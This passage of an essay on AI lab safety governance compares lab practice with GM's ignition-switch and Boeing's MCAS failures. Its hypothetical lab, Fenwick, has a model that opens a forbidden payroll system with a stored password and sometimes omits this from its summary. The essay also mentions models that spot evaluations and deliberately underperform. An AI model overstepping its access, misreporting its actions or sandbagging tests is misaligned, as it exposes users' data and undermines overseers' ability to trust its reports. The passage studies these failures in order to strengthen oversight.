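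The federal government could replace the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In the summer of 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI #179 Part 2* as a federal version of the California and New York laws, including incident reporting. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but its value to people inside the labs would depend on whether it kept California's protections for employees.

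### A troubling test result at an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Fenwick is five weeks from releasing a model that does office work on customers' computers. A tester gives the model 200 bookkeeping tasks and tells it to stay out of the payroll system. In six of the tasks, the model finds a stored password and opens payroll anyway, and in two of those it leaves this out of its summary for the customer. The tester reports the result to the product team.

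Suppose a model uses a password it was told not to use. The product team calls this over-eager use of tools, a quality problem that affects 3% of tasks, and plans to fix it after the launch. The severity of GM's stalls and Boeing's MCAS was also rated too low at the start. People outside the product team should rate the severity. They should ask what else the model might open with such a password, and keep the higher rating until someone shows that the behavior is harmless.

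There is good evidence that early ratings matter, since both companies got them wrong and then spent years working around them. There is less evidence that outside raters do better. Boeing's authorized representatives had a similar role, and many of them reported undue pressure. Fenwick's raters would need a manager whose bonus does not depend on the launch date. Their work would also take a lot of staff time. If a release produces 40 such findings, many of which will turn out to be trivial, and each takes two people two days, that is 160 person-days, or eight people for four weeks.

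The raters call the payroll result serious. At a meeting, staff from safety, product and legal agree that Fenwick should understand it before the launch, but nobody is given the job. To prevent this GM nod, Fenwick should name one person who must report the finding to whoever decides on the release, and set a deadline of, say, ten working days that applies even if the cause is still unknown. GM's investigators in 2012 had most of the facts but no such deadline. Courtland Kelley's deadline may have helped expand an earlier GM recall.

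A deadline also tempts a busy owner to declare the problem solved. If the date passes, the finding should therefore go automatically to more senior management instead of being closed. The owner must read the six transcripts, not just a summary, because Teal's authority at Boeing was of little use without the facts about MCAS.

Meanwhile, an engineer adds a line to the model's instructions forbidding it to use stored passwords, but he doesn't change the version number. The failures stop in the next round of tests, and the owner concludes that the first result was a fluke. GM was misled in the same way because DeGiorgio had left a part number unchanged. Fenwick could avoid the confusion by giving a new version number to every change in the model, its instructions or its monitoring. This would take almost no effort, and nobody at GM ever gave a good reason for not changing the part number.

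In the third week a customer sues because an earlier Fenwick model had opened its personnel files. Fenwick's lawyers hire an expert and ask the owner to wait for the findings. Fenwick should have a rule that safety work never pauses for a lawsuit. Under that rule, the lawyers could keep their own analysis confidential but could not stop anyone from testing the model. Fenwick would sometimes pay for the same tests twice, and a plaintiff might get hold of damaging results. GM's experience suggests that the rule is still worth having. Its investigator waited months for an expert in a case that GM settled for $5 million, and the late recall led to a $900 million forfeiture.

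The lawyers also know of 11 smaller complaints about the earlier model, nine of which they settled cheaply. The people deciding on the release haven't heard of any of the 11. GM's general counsel missed the Cobalt cases partly because only the larger settlements went to him. Fenwick's lawyers should send the facts of every credible safety claim to the people deciding on the release, whatever it cost to settle. GM's lawyers did something similar in 2011, which got the airbag investigation started, and prosecutors later had a monitor check that GM did it routinely. A lab with millions of users will receive many unfounded complaints, though, and someone has to sort them without throwing out the important ones.

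Finally, Fenwick's leaders decide to release the model with a warning in the user guide. The tester and one of the raters still object. Their objection should go to the board's safety committee in their own words before the launch, and the committee should have to answer it in writing. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors would often arrive too late, since a lab can release several models in a quarter.

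The evidence for this last remedy is the weakest. Boeing's directors received Pierson's letters and did nothing, so a board can ignore dissent as easily as a manager can. Requiring an answer should help, especially now that Delaware's courts expect directors to oversee the company's central risks. But no study has tested whether it leads to safer decisions. It would also take up directors' time and create a document that a plaintiff could read to a jury. Some employees would object to every launch, and a board that hears the same objection each time may stop listening, which is a reason to limit the right to people who worked on the tests or the rating.

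### Where the comparison fails

GM's engineers could read the ignition switch's position from a crashed Cobalt, but harm from an AI model is usually harder to trace. If Fenwick's model exposes payroll data and a thief uses it six months later, neither the victim nor Fenwick may ever connect the crime to the model. Even at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had the conversations, nobody can be sure that calling the police in June would have prevented the shooting in February. Lawsuits exposed GM's defect partly because outsiders could examine the wrecked cars, and courts will probably be worse at finding an AI lab's mistakes.

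Regulators also have less control over AI models than over aircraft. No American agency has to certify a model before its release, the way the FAA certifies aircraft. In this respect a lab is more like GM, since American carmakers certify their own cars. But NHTSA can order a recall, whereas SB 53 gives no agency the power to withdraw a model. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

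AI companies also work much faster. In 2012 GM's average case took 46 days to get through the last two stages of the recall process. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. A lab that took 46 days to investigate a warning might have already replaced the model in question, and the new model might have the same fault because it was trained in much the same way.

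GM hesitated to announce a recall before it had parts. A lab that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it for every customer within hours, so it doesn't have that excuse for keeping quiet. But if a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, the developer can't take back the copies people already have.

Test results are also more open to interpretation. GM's switch had a torque specification, and anyone with the right instrument could confirm that it fell short. Fenwick has no such limit on how often a model may disobey. Six failures in 200 tasks are consistent with a true rate between about 1% and 6%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, that would be roughly 11,000 to 64,000 intrusions a day. Even zero failures in 200 tasks would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, or 15,000 intrusions a day. The real number could also be far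 lower, because perhaps few customers leave passwords where the model can find them.

A model may also behave better in a test than in use. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as showing the least it can do, and its framework allows for models that recognize an evaluation and deliberately underperform. A product manager who wants to launch or a tester who is worried can therefore nearly always find an honest reason to doubt a result they don't like. GM's engineers had no such excuse once they had measured the switches properly in May 2012.

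Cost is a more serious argument for a lab than it was for GM, which could have fitted a better switch for less than a dollar a car. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach needs about 20% more computing power, according to The Next Web, and the company has made it compulsory for its most capable training runs. Given that expense, managers can reasonably ask whether the danger is real, but they will often have to decide before anyone knows.
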